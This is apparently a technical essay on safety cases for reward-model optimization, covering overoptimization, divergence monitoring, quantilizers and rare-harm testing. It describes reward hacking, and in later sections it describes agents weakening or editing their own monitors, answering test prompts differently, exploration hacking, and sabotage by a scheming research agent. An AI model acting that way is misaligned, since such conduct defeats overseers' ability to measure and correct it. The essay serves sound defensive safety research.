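Their doubt about numerical rewards is reasonable for creative writing but less convincing for a safety case, which has to distinguish a clumsy answer from a dangerous one. If every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and a win rate of 54% means that accuracy rose by 8 percentage points. Otherwise, the developer needs labels that record how bad each answer is.

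### Evidence for a budget condition

The best evidence comes from running the search at several strengths, including some well past the intended budget, and having people score fresh samples of the outputs. Searching harder than planned brings out errors that the reward model scores highly, so testers can find them before customers do. Suppose the developer plans to use four draws in the three-output example. Best-of-4 returns C only 4% of the time, so a sample of 50 labeled outputs would miss it in 13% of tests. At 64 draws, C makes up 47% of the results, and a sample of the same size would include it about 24 times.

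For best-of-N, one large pool of draws per prompt is enough for the whole sweep. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both average over all size-N subsets of a pool. For reinforcement learning, the developer has to continue the training run in a test setting and label saved checkpoints.

Knowing the shape of the curve can reduce the number of labels needed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, expected true reward has at most one peak as N grows. If the curve rises and then falls, true reward at every intermediate N is at least as high as at the worse of the two ends, so a developer who finds that best-of-64 beats the reference policy can accept every N in between. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that the curve can also fall first and then recover, in which case checking only the ends would miss the dip.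 An average over prompts with different peaks may also have several peaks. A few intermediate values of N are therefore worth labelling.

As with coverage checks, the labels should come from people who did not label the reward model's training data. Most published curves use a second learned model as the ground truth instead of human labels, so they are good evidence about the typical shape of overoptimization but poor evidence that a particular system is within its safe range.

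A sweep covers only the search that the developer knows about, so the safety case also needs complete logs. These should list abandoned runs, rejected reward models, prompt versions and every choice made using the evaluation labels. A log that starts with the successful run omits the selection that produced that run.

The developer can make the condition hold after release by fixing N in the serving software, keeping the reward model private and limiting how many replies a user can request. Users can get around the last limit by rewording a request or opening several accounts, so the premise should include a plausible allowance for resampling under that limit, and the sweep should go beyond the combined total of draws. With four draws per reply and an allowance of four replies, the sweep should go well past 16. According to the table of normal scores, a guaranteed gain of 0.04 for the system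 alone falls to zero once users have used their full allowance.

### A more capable optimizer

One objection is that a nominal budget limits optimization less as models improve. In the same thousand training steps, a better algorithm or a faster-learning model may find flaws in the reward model that a weaker one would have missed.

Gao and colleagues found some evidence against this. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, expecting the larger one to overoptimize sooner. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and the larger policy had moved less from its starting point after the same number of steps. But they tested only two sizes, both small by current standards. They also warn that their curves may not hold once a model is capable enough to manipulate its reward model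 deliberately.

The objection seems right about steps, compute and any other budget whose link to divergence is only a measured trend, because a developer who changes the model or the algorithm has to repeat the sweep. The objection has less force against a limit on divergence, because the central inequality already assumes the worst policy within the limit. A better optimizer can move the result from typical behavior toward the worst case, for example by eliminating the gain of 0.15 at 16 draws in the table of normal scores, but the result can't be worse than the bound.

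The bound has to use the new model's error spread. Suppose a more fluent reference policy gives C 4% of the time instead of 1%, and B correspondingly less often. Best-of-16 used to raise true reward from 0.612 to 0.681. With the same reward model, it now lowers true reward from 0.588 to 0.416. The error spread has nearly doubled, from 0.10 to 0.20, and a developer who reuses the old figure because the budget hasn't changed will miss the increase, which a new measurement has a good chance of revealing.

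## Monitoring the divergence and acting on a breach

A limit on divergence supports a safety case only while someone measures the divergence and acts when it gets too large. For a language model, this requires a frozen copy of the reference policy. The developer samples answers from the optimized policy, computes each answer's log probability under both models, and subtracts the reference model's value from the optimized model's. The average of these differences, or log ratios, estimates the KL divergence. Nobody has to judge whether the answers are good, so the developer can repeat the check throughout training.

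If a model reasons before it answers, the log ratio covers both the reasoning and the answer. Their joint divergence is at least as large as the divergence of the answer alone, so a limit on the joint divergence is safe but may be stricter than necessary.

### Estimating KL from samples

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared estimators on a GPT-2 model they had tuned to write positive film reviews. The plain average of log ratios is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a batch, although KL is never negative. A popular correction adds the inverse density ratio minus one, which averages zero in theory and prevents negative values. With one answer per prompt, averaged over 512 prompts, the plain estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the corrected estimate was 6.28 nats with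 a standard deviation of 2.54.

The correction performs poorly when the reference policy favored outputs that the tuned model now rarely writes. The added term is very large for those outputs, and its variance is unbounded on some prompts. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average estimate to numerical instability. Underestimating the divergence is more dangerous for a safety case than overestimating it.

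Their own estimator computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. Its estimates are never negative, and it needs no extra model runs. It cut the standard deviation to 0.11, so about half as many answers give the same precision.

The choice of estimator also affects training, because software may differentiate the estimate directly to get the penalty's effect on the weights. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derive the average result for three common estimators. Here $\ell$ is the log ratio of an answer drawn from the optimized policy.

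| Estimator | Average value | Average effect when differentiated as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell$ | KL | None |
| $\ell^2/2$ | Generally not KL | Reduces KL |
| $\ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$ | KL | Reduces the KL from the reference policy to the optimized one |

A run can therefore list a penalty coefficient in its settings but have no working penalty. The safety case should include a measured divergence as well as the coefficient.

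Some training runs also clip extreme log ratios to keep a few odd answers from destabilizing training. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces noise but adds a bias that more data doesn't remove. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a log ratio of 50. Those answers add 0.5 nats to the average, but only 0.1 after clipping at 10. With 1,000 prompts and one answer each, Tang and colleagues' rule for balancing noise against bias would clip the largest 19% of log ratios. That may work well for training, but the clipped answers are the most important ones to monitor, so the developer should store the unclipped values.

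Their bounds also favor many prompts over many answers to each. If a new prompt takes no extra compute to process, one answer per prompt is best. If processing it takes eight times as much compute as generating an answer, four is best.

### Chi-squared and the outputs nobody sampled

The same log ratios can be used to estimate chi-squared by exponentiating each one, taking the average and subtracting one. If training raises the probability of one answer from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, chi-squared is about 10. But a sample of 1,000 answers misses that answer nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then near zero. The spread of the sample doesn't reveal the error either, because every ratio in it is close to 1.

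A KL estimate can at least show that a policy has broken a chi-squared limit. Chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}-1$, so a policy whose KL exceeds 0.69 nats has broken a chi-squared limit of 1. The film-review model, at 6.76 nats, has a chi-squared divergence of at least 860. With an error spread of 0.10, the penalty $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$ would be at least 2.9, which is too large to be useful on a reward scale from 0 to 1. If the error were sub-Gaussian with $s = 0.10$, the KL bound would still allow the average error to rise by up to 0.37. This is one small model, but it suggests that ordinary preference tuning can easily take a policy outside the range where the chi-squared bound is useful.

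The developer can enforce a chi-squared limit instead of estimating the divergence. The serving software computes each complete answer's density ratio and, if the ratio exceeds some $W$, replaces the answer with a fresh one from the reference policy. The answers it keeps are at most $W$ times as likely as under the reference policy, and the replacements add at most the reference policy's own probability. No output is more than $W+1$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so chi-squared is at most $W$. This would suit a lightly tuned model. The film-review model's typical ratio is already in the hundreds, so a small $W$ would replace nearly everything it writes.

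### Averages over prompts and steps

A low average can hide a large change on a few prompts. Suppose KL is 0.01 nats on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, perhaps questions about drug doses, the optimized policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in 150 times, which makes KL 5 nats. The overall average is 0.06 nats, and most people would conclude that the model had hardly changed. Chi-squared is 149 on the drug questions, which raises its average over all prompts to about 1.5. A test on 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of including no drug questions.

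The developer should measure divergence separately for each group of prompts that has its own premise, and look at the largest values as well as the mean. Sensitive groups need their own samples, since random traffic may contain too few prompts from them.

Long tasks raise a similar problem, because the KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps. The environment's responses don't add to it, because they have the same probabilities under both policies given the same history and action. If an agent takes 400 actions and diverges by 0.01 nats at each, the total is 4 nats.

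Chi-squared grows faster because $1+\chi^2$ multiplies from step to step. If chi-squared is 0.02 at every step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, then over a 400-step task it reaches $1.02^{400}-1$, or about 2,750. To keep chi-squared for the whole task below 1, every step would have to stay below about 0.0017.

### Learned detectors

For agents, the developer may prefer to compare occupancy measures with a discriminator like that of Laidlaw and colleagues. Its output $d$ approximates the log density ratio, so averaging $e^d - 1$ over the optimized policy's behavior estimates chi-squared. The exponential magnifies the discriminator's errors. If the true log ratio is 5 and the discriminator gives 3, it understates the density ratio by a factor of more than seven. When the reward depends only on the situation, their guarantee also holds if the comparison leaves out actions, which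 gives the discriminator less to learn.

A developer can test a discriminator before relying on it. Two batches of the reference policy's own behavior should give a divergence near zero, and a batch with a planted change of known size should give a divergence that roughly matches that size. A discriminator that passes both tests could still miss a change rarer than the planted one.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for signs of reward hacking inside the reward model. They train it to compress each answer into a vector that keeps only the information useful for predicting human preferences. The reference policy's answers form a cluster of vectors. The monitor counts how many of the optimized policy's answers fall unusually far from this cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape. If the vectors follow a bell curve in every direction,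 a cutoff of $p < 0.01$ flags about 1% of the reference policy's answers. That is about ten in a sample of 1,000, so 20 or more from the optimized policy would be strong evidence of a change.

Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. The share of outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in runs where hacking began. Miao and colleagues suggest using this share to decide when to stop training.

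This signal doesn't bound regret. The experiments used GPT-4 to check for known patterns such as excessive caution and padding, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar hacks. An answer like C, which the reward model wrongly scores very highly, might also fall inside the cluster. In a standard reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacking, so the developer would have to train the special kind of reward model. The outlier share is probably best used as an early alarm alongside a divergence estimate.

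The distance from the cluster is also less useful as an alarm once training uses it. Miao and colleagues add this distance to the training objective as a penalty, which reduces hacking as measured in other ways. But a policy trained to keep the distance small will tend to look normal by that measure, even if it has found another way to hack.

### Training runs without a fixed reference

The standard description of reinforcement learning from human feedback still includes a KL penalty toward a reference policy, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but published research runs vary. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for work on catalytic materials, keeps a penalty toward its fine-tuned starting model. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason with tools, sets the penalty coefficient to 0.0 in a run of up to 1,000 steps. These are small projects (*DeepTool*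 used at most four GPUs) and don't settle which practice the largest developers follow, so a reviewer has to ask whether the particular run uses a penalty.

Even when the loss includes a divergence penalty, the penalty's effect needs checking. *CatalyticMLLM* writes the penalty as the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy, averaged over the answer's length, and differentiates it directly. If the code follows this formula and trains on fresh samples, the penalty does not, on average, pull the policy toward the reference policy.

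*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the penalty coefficient is zero, the objective doesn't include the starting model. Clipping each policy update doesn't replace the penalty, because it only restrains how far one update moves from the policy that generated the batch, and many small updates can still take the policy far from the starting model.

A bounded-regret premise requires only that the final divergence be within the limit, so training doesn't need a divergence penalty. The developer can measure the divergence in any run by keeping a frozen copy of the starting model. But without a penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the divergence small, and a long run may well exceed any useful limit. The developer then has to stop early or support the trained policy with labels on its outputs. That policy can still serve as the reference for a later premise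 about best-of-N.

Some runs keep the KL penalty but move the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) resets the reference to the current policy, usually every 200 steps, and gets better results than with a weaker penalty toward a fixed reference. Gradually weakening the penalty also helps, but less. Developers therefore have good reason to use resets, but resets make the logged KL misleading. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives that $m$ rounds with a reset reference are equivalent to one optimization against the original reference with the penalty divided by $m$.

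The table applies this to the three-output example, with a penalty coefficient of 0.2 and each round run to its optimum.

| Round | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference | Share of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 5% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.47 | 34% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 3.33 | 79% | 0.17 |

The logged divergence falls while the policy gets much worse. A moving-average reference, which *EMA Policy Gradient* uses, can hide drift in the same way. The premise has to specify one stored version of the reference policy. The developer has to measure divergence from that version unless they have remeasured the error spread on a newer version's outputs.

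### Threshold, margin and response

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful model for the rest of the condition. It covers people who try to get dangerous help from an AI assistant. A team of hired attackers keeps testing the safeguards after release, and the developer estimates what the risk could be one month ahead, where one month stands in for the time the developer needs to react. The developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the forecast crosses the threshold.

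An alarm for divergence can be set below the KL limit to leave time to stop the run. If the reward model's error is sub-Gaussian with $s = 0.10$, a limit of 0.50 nats keeps the rise in average error to at most 0.10. Suppose the KL estimate is accurate to within 0.05, the developer checks it every 50 steps, and stopping the run takes another 10. Suppose also that KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues observed without a KL penalty, and would reach the limit at step 1,000. To stop the run by then, KL must cross the alarm level by step 940, when it would be 0.44. Because the estimate could be 0.05 too low, the developer would set the alarm at 0.39.

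The confidence level has to cover all the checks together. If a developer makes 20 independent checks at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one gives a wrong result is 64%. Using 99.75% confidence for each check keeps that chance to 5%.

After release, the developer should repeat the measurement on recent traffic, and whenever someone changes the sampling settings or the number of draws.

A breach removes the reason to believe that regret is within the bound, though it doesn't show that the system has caused harm. The right response depends on what can restore that reason.

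| Finding | Response | What the developer can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| KL passes the alarm level during training | Stop and roll back to a checkpoint below the alarm | The original premise, for that checkpoint |
| KL is over the limit, but the new policy seems better | Label its outputs and measure true reward and the error spread again | A new premise with this policy as the reference |
| One group of prompts exceeds its limit after release | Send that group to the reference policy | The original premise, with that group excluded |
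| Measurements are missing or contradict each other | Withdraw the claim until someone finds the cause | Nothing that depends on the premise |

The developer should choose its responses to a breach before the run starts. Otherwise, the people deciding whether a breach matters may also be the ones waiting to release the model.

Rolling back can also weaken the evidence, because a developer who restarts with a new random seed whenever the alarm sounds is selecting runs that don't set it off. This does little damage if the alarm uses well-measured KL, but if it uses the outlier share, the selection favors hacks that the detector misses. The log of abandoned runs, which a budget condition requires, should therefore give the cause of each restart.

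### Safety performance indicators

Self-driving car engineers have a standard form for such conditions. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A camera's rate of missed detections becomes an indicator only after someone works out how many misses the safety case allows. Similarly, a chart of KL during training is only a metric until the developer ties it to the claim that KL is at most 0.50 nats and sets a threshold.

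Some indicators are meaningful only across a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometers, a single incident doesn't refute it, so engineers have to check how far the fleet has driven. Rare harmful answers need to be judged the same way, against the number of conversations. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, also use the measurements to revise the safety case's risk assessment, with an autonomously taxiing aircraft as their example.

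*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 requires leading indicators, which warn of trouble before a loss, in addition to lagging ones, such as collisions. For a reward-model premise, divergence is a leading indicator, and labels on answers that users have already received are a lagging one. The responses the paper describes range from lowering a vehicle's speed to grounding the fleet.

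They also stress that a claim can be false without any indicator crossing its threshold. They therefore propose indicators that check the others, including one for losses that occur when no lower-level indicator has given a warning. That indicator is especially informative for a bounded-regret premise. The central inequality is a theorem, so if labels show a larger loss than the bound allows, and sampling error can't explain it, the divergence or the error spread must be larger than the developer thought. A shift in the prompts could cause either.

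Frontier AI safety cases have less developed procedures for monitoring and updating. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case until they decommission the system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves updating confidence from safety performance indicators to future work.

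A safety case that changes with new measurements is often called dynamic. UL 4600's indicators usefully add a threshold, set in advance, for deciding when a claim has failed. They are harder to apply to a reward model than to a car, because a collision is usually obvious but a polished wrong answer may go unnoticed unless an expert labels it.

### When the system can affect its monitor

An optimized AI system might also interfere with its own indicators, which car engineers don't usually have to worry about with a car. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

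How much this objection matters depends on the monitor. A model can't misreport its log-probabilities as it could its intentions, because the software reads them from the same calculation that produces the answer. Learned detectors are less reliable, since training may find behavior that they misjudge. Both kinds of monitor can fail if the sampled prompts don't represent real use. If the policy recognizes test prompts and answers them differently, even an exact calculation gives the wrong figure for deployment. Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on an explicit claim that the model's behavior in evaluations represents its behavior in deployment. Developers can avoid much of the problem by monitoring answers sampled from live traffic.

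An agent that works on the developer's own systems could interfere more directly by editing the logs, raising the threshold or replacing the stored reference model. The developer can deny it write access to all three and have a separate team recompute some of the log ratios. Missing data should count as a breach, so that the agent can't preserve the claim by switching the monitor off. The developer can also occasionally send the monitor answers from a policy known to exceed the limit. If the alarm doesn't go off, the monitor has failed, and its earlier readings below the limit no longer support the premise until someone finds out when the failure began.

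## From bounded regret to a claim about harm

A bounded-regret premise limits how far a policy's average true reward can fall. A safety case usually needs a claim about harm, such as "at most 20 answers in a million contain dangerous instructions". The premise supports such a claim only if the true reward counts the harm in question and the limit is tight enough to control rare events.

### Pricing the harm

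The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. Its regret, measured in money, could be zero even if it caused one. A language model's true reward can also leave out harm. If true reward is the share of correct answers, then correct instructions for making a nerve agent count as a success, and no bound on regret limits how often the model gives them.

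A regret bound can allow harmful answers even if they get the lowest reward on the scale. In the three-output example, suppose a harmful answer earns 0. A policy could replace 16% of the reference policy's answers with harmful ones, and expected true reward would fall only from 0.612 to 0.514, a drop within a regret allowance of 0.10.

The developer could instead subtract a large penalty $L$ for each harmful answer from an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. If regret against the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$, the share of harmful answers can exceed the reference policy's share by at most $(\varepsilon+1)/L$. The bound includes the 1 because a higher ordinary reward could offset some of the penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and $L = 100{,}000$, the increase is at most 11 in a million, which seems to be what the safety case needs.

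But the weight $L$ on harm also multiplies the reward model's errors. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the reward model misses it, that mistake alone makes the error spread $\sigma$ about $L\sqrt{10^{-6}}$, or 100. Best-of-16 has a chi-squared divergence of 7.26, so the penalty $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 269, and the developer can't support an $\varepsilon$ of 0.10. Dividing 269 by $L$ gives a possible rise of 0.27 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers. Doubling $L$ doubles the penalty too, so this figure doesn't change. It is simpler to leave $L$ out and make a separate claim about the probability of harm.

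### A one-in-a-million output

Let $p$ be the share of harmful answers under the reference policy and $q$ their share under the optimized policy. Each measure of divergence puts a ceiling on $q$:

$$q \le Wp, \qquad q \le p + \sqrt{p(1-p)\,\chi^2}, \qquad q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first follows directly from a maximum density ratio of $W$. The second is the central inequality applied to a quantity that is 1 for harmful answers and 0 otherwise. The third holds because sorting outputs into two classes can't increase the KL divergence. The table uses the divergences of best-of-16.

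| What the developer limits | Value | Ceiling if the reference share is one in a million | Ceiling if it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio | 16 | 0.0016% | 0.0000016% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | 0.27% | 0.0085% |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 16.5% | 10.5% |

The three rows correspond to 16, about 2,700 and about 165,000 harmful answers per million. Best-of-16 can never exceed the first row. The other two apply to a policy with the same divergence but no cap on its density ratios, such as one trained with reinforcement learning.

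KL limits may be adequate for average quality, but they are close to useless for bounding rare harm. As the last column shows, making the reference policy a thousand times safer lowers the ceiling on harm only from 16.5% to 10.5% under a KL limit. To guarantee a harm rate of at most 16 in a million from a KL limit alone, the developer would have to keep the total divergence below 0.00003 nats, which would allow almost no optimization.

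None of the three formulas contains the reward model's error. If the developer caps the density ratio, the claim about harm depends only on the reference policy's harm rate and the cap, and it holds even if the reward model gives the most dangerous answer the highest score. The developer still needs the regret premise to claim that answers are good on average, but can make the claim about rare harm without it.

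The cap has to cover the whole task. Suppose an agent can cause a disaster only by taking five particular steps in a row, and the reference policy takes each step about once in 16 times. The full sequence then has a probability of about one in a million. If the developer runs best-of-16 separately at every step and the reward model scores each of these steps above the alternatives, the sequence occurs in about 11% of runs. The per-step caps multiply to 16⁵, or about a million, which is too large to limit the probability of the sequence.

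### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 to build the density-ratio cap into the decision rule. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the definition and main theorems. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by their proxy score and samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. (The developer chooses this $q$, unlike the harmful share above.) No output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution. If the base distribution's expected hidden cost (cost that the proxy leaves out) is at most $k$, the quantilizer's is at most $k/q$.

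With $q = 1/16$, the quantilizer has the same guarantee about hidden cost as best-of-16, but its answers score higher on average, at the 97th percentile of the reference policy's outputs rather than the 94th. This is because best-of-16 makes only the very top outputs 16 times as likely, while the quantilizer does so for every output in the top sixteenth. A developer could approximate the quantilizer by drawing 160 outputs and picking one of the ten highest-scoring at random, which still makes no output more than 16 times as likely as under the reference policy.

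Taylor's second theorem is that if the hidden cost can be any non-negative function whose average under the base distribution is at most $k$, no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee than a suitably chosen quantilizer. The output a policy boosts most might carry all the hidden cost, so there is no reason to boost any output in the selected group more than the others. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this optimality result the important part of the work. In the comment's plain-English version, someone who can specify a safe policy but knows only that the costs are never negative might as well use something like a quantilizer.

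The guarantee is weaker if costs can be negative. Carey extends it to proxies that can also undervalue an output, by up to $c$, and the guaranteed performance then falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$, or $15c$ when $q$ is 1/16. This is because hidden benefits can make the base distribution's average hidden cost look small, and selection can keep the costs while losing the benefits. If there is no limit on how much the proxy can undervalue outputs, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. A safety case should therefore count harmful answers directly, since their number can't be negative, instead of using an average in which good answers offset harmful ones.

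Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. One was a pinball game in which the explicit reward was the game score, and the designer's unstated wish was that the player not trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points forever. Pure optimizers exploited the explicit reward in all three tasks, and quantilizers beat them. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than plain imitation on a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theorem applied.

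Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations. The theorem covers the exact quantilizer distribution, and a network that approximates it may give some outputs far more probability than the cap allows. Selecting among draws from the reference policy avoids this problem, because the number of draws is enough to establish the cap.

### Testing for a rare failure

All of this assumes that the reference policy's rate of harmful answers is at most one in a million. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a sample of $n$ answers would contain no harmful ones with probability $(1-10^{-6})^n$. This probability falls to 5% at about three million answers, so three million reviewed answers without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. If reviewers find one failure, they need about 4.7 million answers in total for the same confidence.

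Reviewing three million answers at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Most developers would use an automatic classifier for nearly all of the review, so the claim would have to account for the harmful answers the classifier misses. If it catches 80% of them, the same clean result supports only the weaker claim of a rate below 1.25 in a million. If it misses a whole kind of harmful answer that the reward model also misses, a clean result provides no evidence about that kind, however large the sample.

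A developer who wants best-of-16 itself to stay below one in a million could show that the reference policy stays below one in 16 million, which takes 48 million clean reviews. Reviewing the answers that best-of-16 selects takes only three million clean reviews. The system still has to generate 48 million draws, but generating a draw takes much less work than reviewing one. As with average reward, testing the final outputs is better for a single fixed system, and the density-ratio cap is more useful for extending the result, for example to customers who resample.

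The number of answers also matters. If a system gives ten million answers a day and one in a million is harmful, it gives ten harmful answers a day, and best-of-16 could raise that to 160. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each answer can do, and for the worst harms it clearly isn't. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If a system gives a billion answers a year, any one of which might cause such an event, the rate per answer would have to be below one in 10¹⁶, which no test can show. A safety case for such harms needs barriers outside the model, and the premise about the reward model can be at most a small part of it.

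### How doubt adds up

The claim that best-of-16 gives at most 16 harmful answers in a million depends on four conditions. The reference rate must be at most one in a million, the reviewers must recognize the harm, the tested prompts must match real ones, and nobody may exceed 16 draws in total. A regret premise depends on about as many conditions, which concern the error spread, coverage, divergence and budget.

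If a developer is 95% confident of each of four conditions, its confidence that all four hold may be only 80%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the two simplest ways to combine the confidences. The sum of doubts subtracts the four 5% doubts from 100%, which gives a lower limit of 80%. The product rule multiplies the confidences and gives 81.5%, but only if the conditions are independent. The sum of doubts is valid without independence, although the paper says that both methods assume it. Doubts about a reward model often share a cause, such as one team of labellers, in which case the joint confidence could be as high as 95%. A safety case should still quote 80% unless the developer can show how the doubts are related.

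The paper applied both rules to a small part of a cyber safety case, the claim that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim has seven components. With illustrative confidences that included 60%, 80% and 90%, the product rule gave 20% confidence in the claim and the sum of doubts gave zero. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, which the paper describes as likely to be very hard.

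Doubts about sampling can be reduced with relatively few extra reviews. If four conditions each hold with 98.75% confidence, all four hold together with at least 95% confidence, and raising a clean test from 95% to 98.75% confidence takes 4.4 million reviews instead of three million. The other doubts are the main problem, because a larger sample doesn't help if reviewers can't recognize the harm or the prompts don't match real use.

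Those doubts can easily outweigh the number in the claim. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. The full probability is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

Suppose that all four conditions hold with probability 80%, and that harmful answers occur 1,000 times in a million if any condition fails. The expected rate is then 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 1,000, or about 213 in a million. Cutting the draws from 16 to 8 lowers it only to about 206, because nearly all the risk comes from the second term.

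Ord and colleagues divide an argument's possible faults into theory, model and calculation. The theory here is elementary probability, which is very unlikely to be wrong. The calculation is code that someone has to check, and they consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. The model includes the assumptions about reviewers and prompts, and is probably the weakest part. Ord and colleagues recommend a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If the developer adds an independent safeguard that could also keep harm to 16 in a million and also has a 20% chance of failing, both fail only 4% of the time, and the expected rate drops to about 55 in a million. The safeguard has to be independent in practice, though, and an output filter trained on the same labels as the reward model probably isn't.

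### A safety case built on an error rate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows what a complete argument from training to a claim about harm might look like. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data center for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data center. Debate supplies the training signal, with a simulated human as the judge.

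The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. With continued training during deployment, the error rate does not drift above $\varepsilon$.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

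Here $\varepsilon$ is a share of wrong answers or actions, whereas in the regret premise it was an amount of lost reward. Otherwise the two arguments have the same structure. In both, the second claim is about how reliable the training signal is, the third is about whether that reliability holds for the behavior that actually occurs, and the fourth is about how much harm the remaining errors can do.

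The support for the first claim has a large gap because nobody yet has a robust way to rule out what the sketch calls exploration hacking, where a system avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. This gap has less effect on a reward-model premise that rests on the final policy's measured behavior, because that premise doesn't need training to have reached an optimum.

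For the fourth claim, the sketch assumes every remaining error is the worst possible, because the developer can't tell where the judges fail. It then argues that effective sabotage would take at least $Z$ bad actions, and that the agent can't get that many past the training signal in one run. The company also runs several further debates on the finished paper and uses it only if it passes all of them.

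An average error rate supports this step less than it appears to, because errors can cluster in a few runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes five errors. If errors occur independently, about 0.4% of runs will have five or more. But an agent that made five errors in one run out of five, and none in the others, would have the same error rate and could sabotage 20% of its runs. The sketch assumes a scheming system, so the developer should use the 20% figure unless there is evidence that errors don't cluster.

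### Regret over time

The third and fourth claims depend on the setting being low-stakes, so that a few bad decisions matter little. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, gives a formal version of this condition with three quantities. The largest difference that any single decision can make to total value is $\rho$, assuming that all later decisions are aligned. The latency $k$ is the delay, in decisions, before training can take account of what happened. The total number of decisions is $T$. The goal is for the system's total value to be within

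$$O(\rho\, k \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model would have achieved.

If we start with a history in which every decision is aligned and swap in the system's actual decisions one at a time, the total loss is the sum of the losses from the swaps. Online learning theory bounds such sums for a learner that keeps updating on new data, provided its loss function is convex. A neural network's loss function isn't convex, so nobody has proved the bound for systems like these, although Christiano argues that something similar should hold in practice.

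Suppose the worst decision wastes one hour of research time, 100 decisions pass before retraining takes effect ($k = 100$), and the hidden constant is 1. After 10,000 decisions the bound is 10,000 hours, the same as if every decision were the worst possible. After a million decisions it is 100,000 hours, or six minutes per decision. The guarantee is informative only when $T$ is well above $k^2$.

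That bound also assumes a perfect training objective. With residual errors, the debate sketch gives $O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T)$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the rate of mistakes that the training signal can't detect and retraining therefore can't correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, the second term adds only 1,000 hours after a million decisions, but it grows in proportion to $T$, so its average per decision never shrinks.

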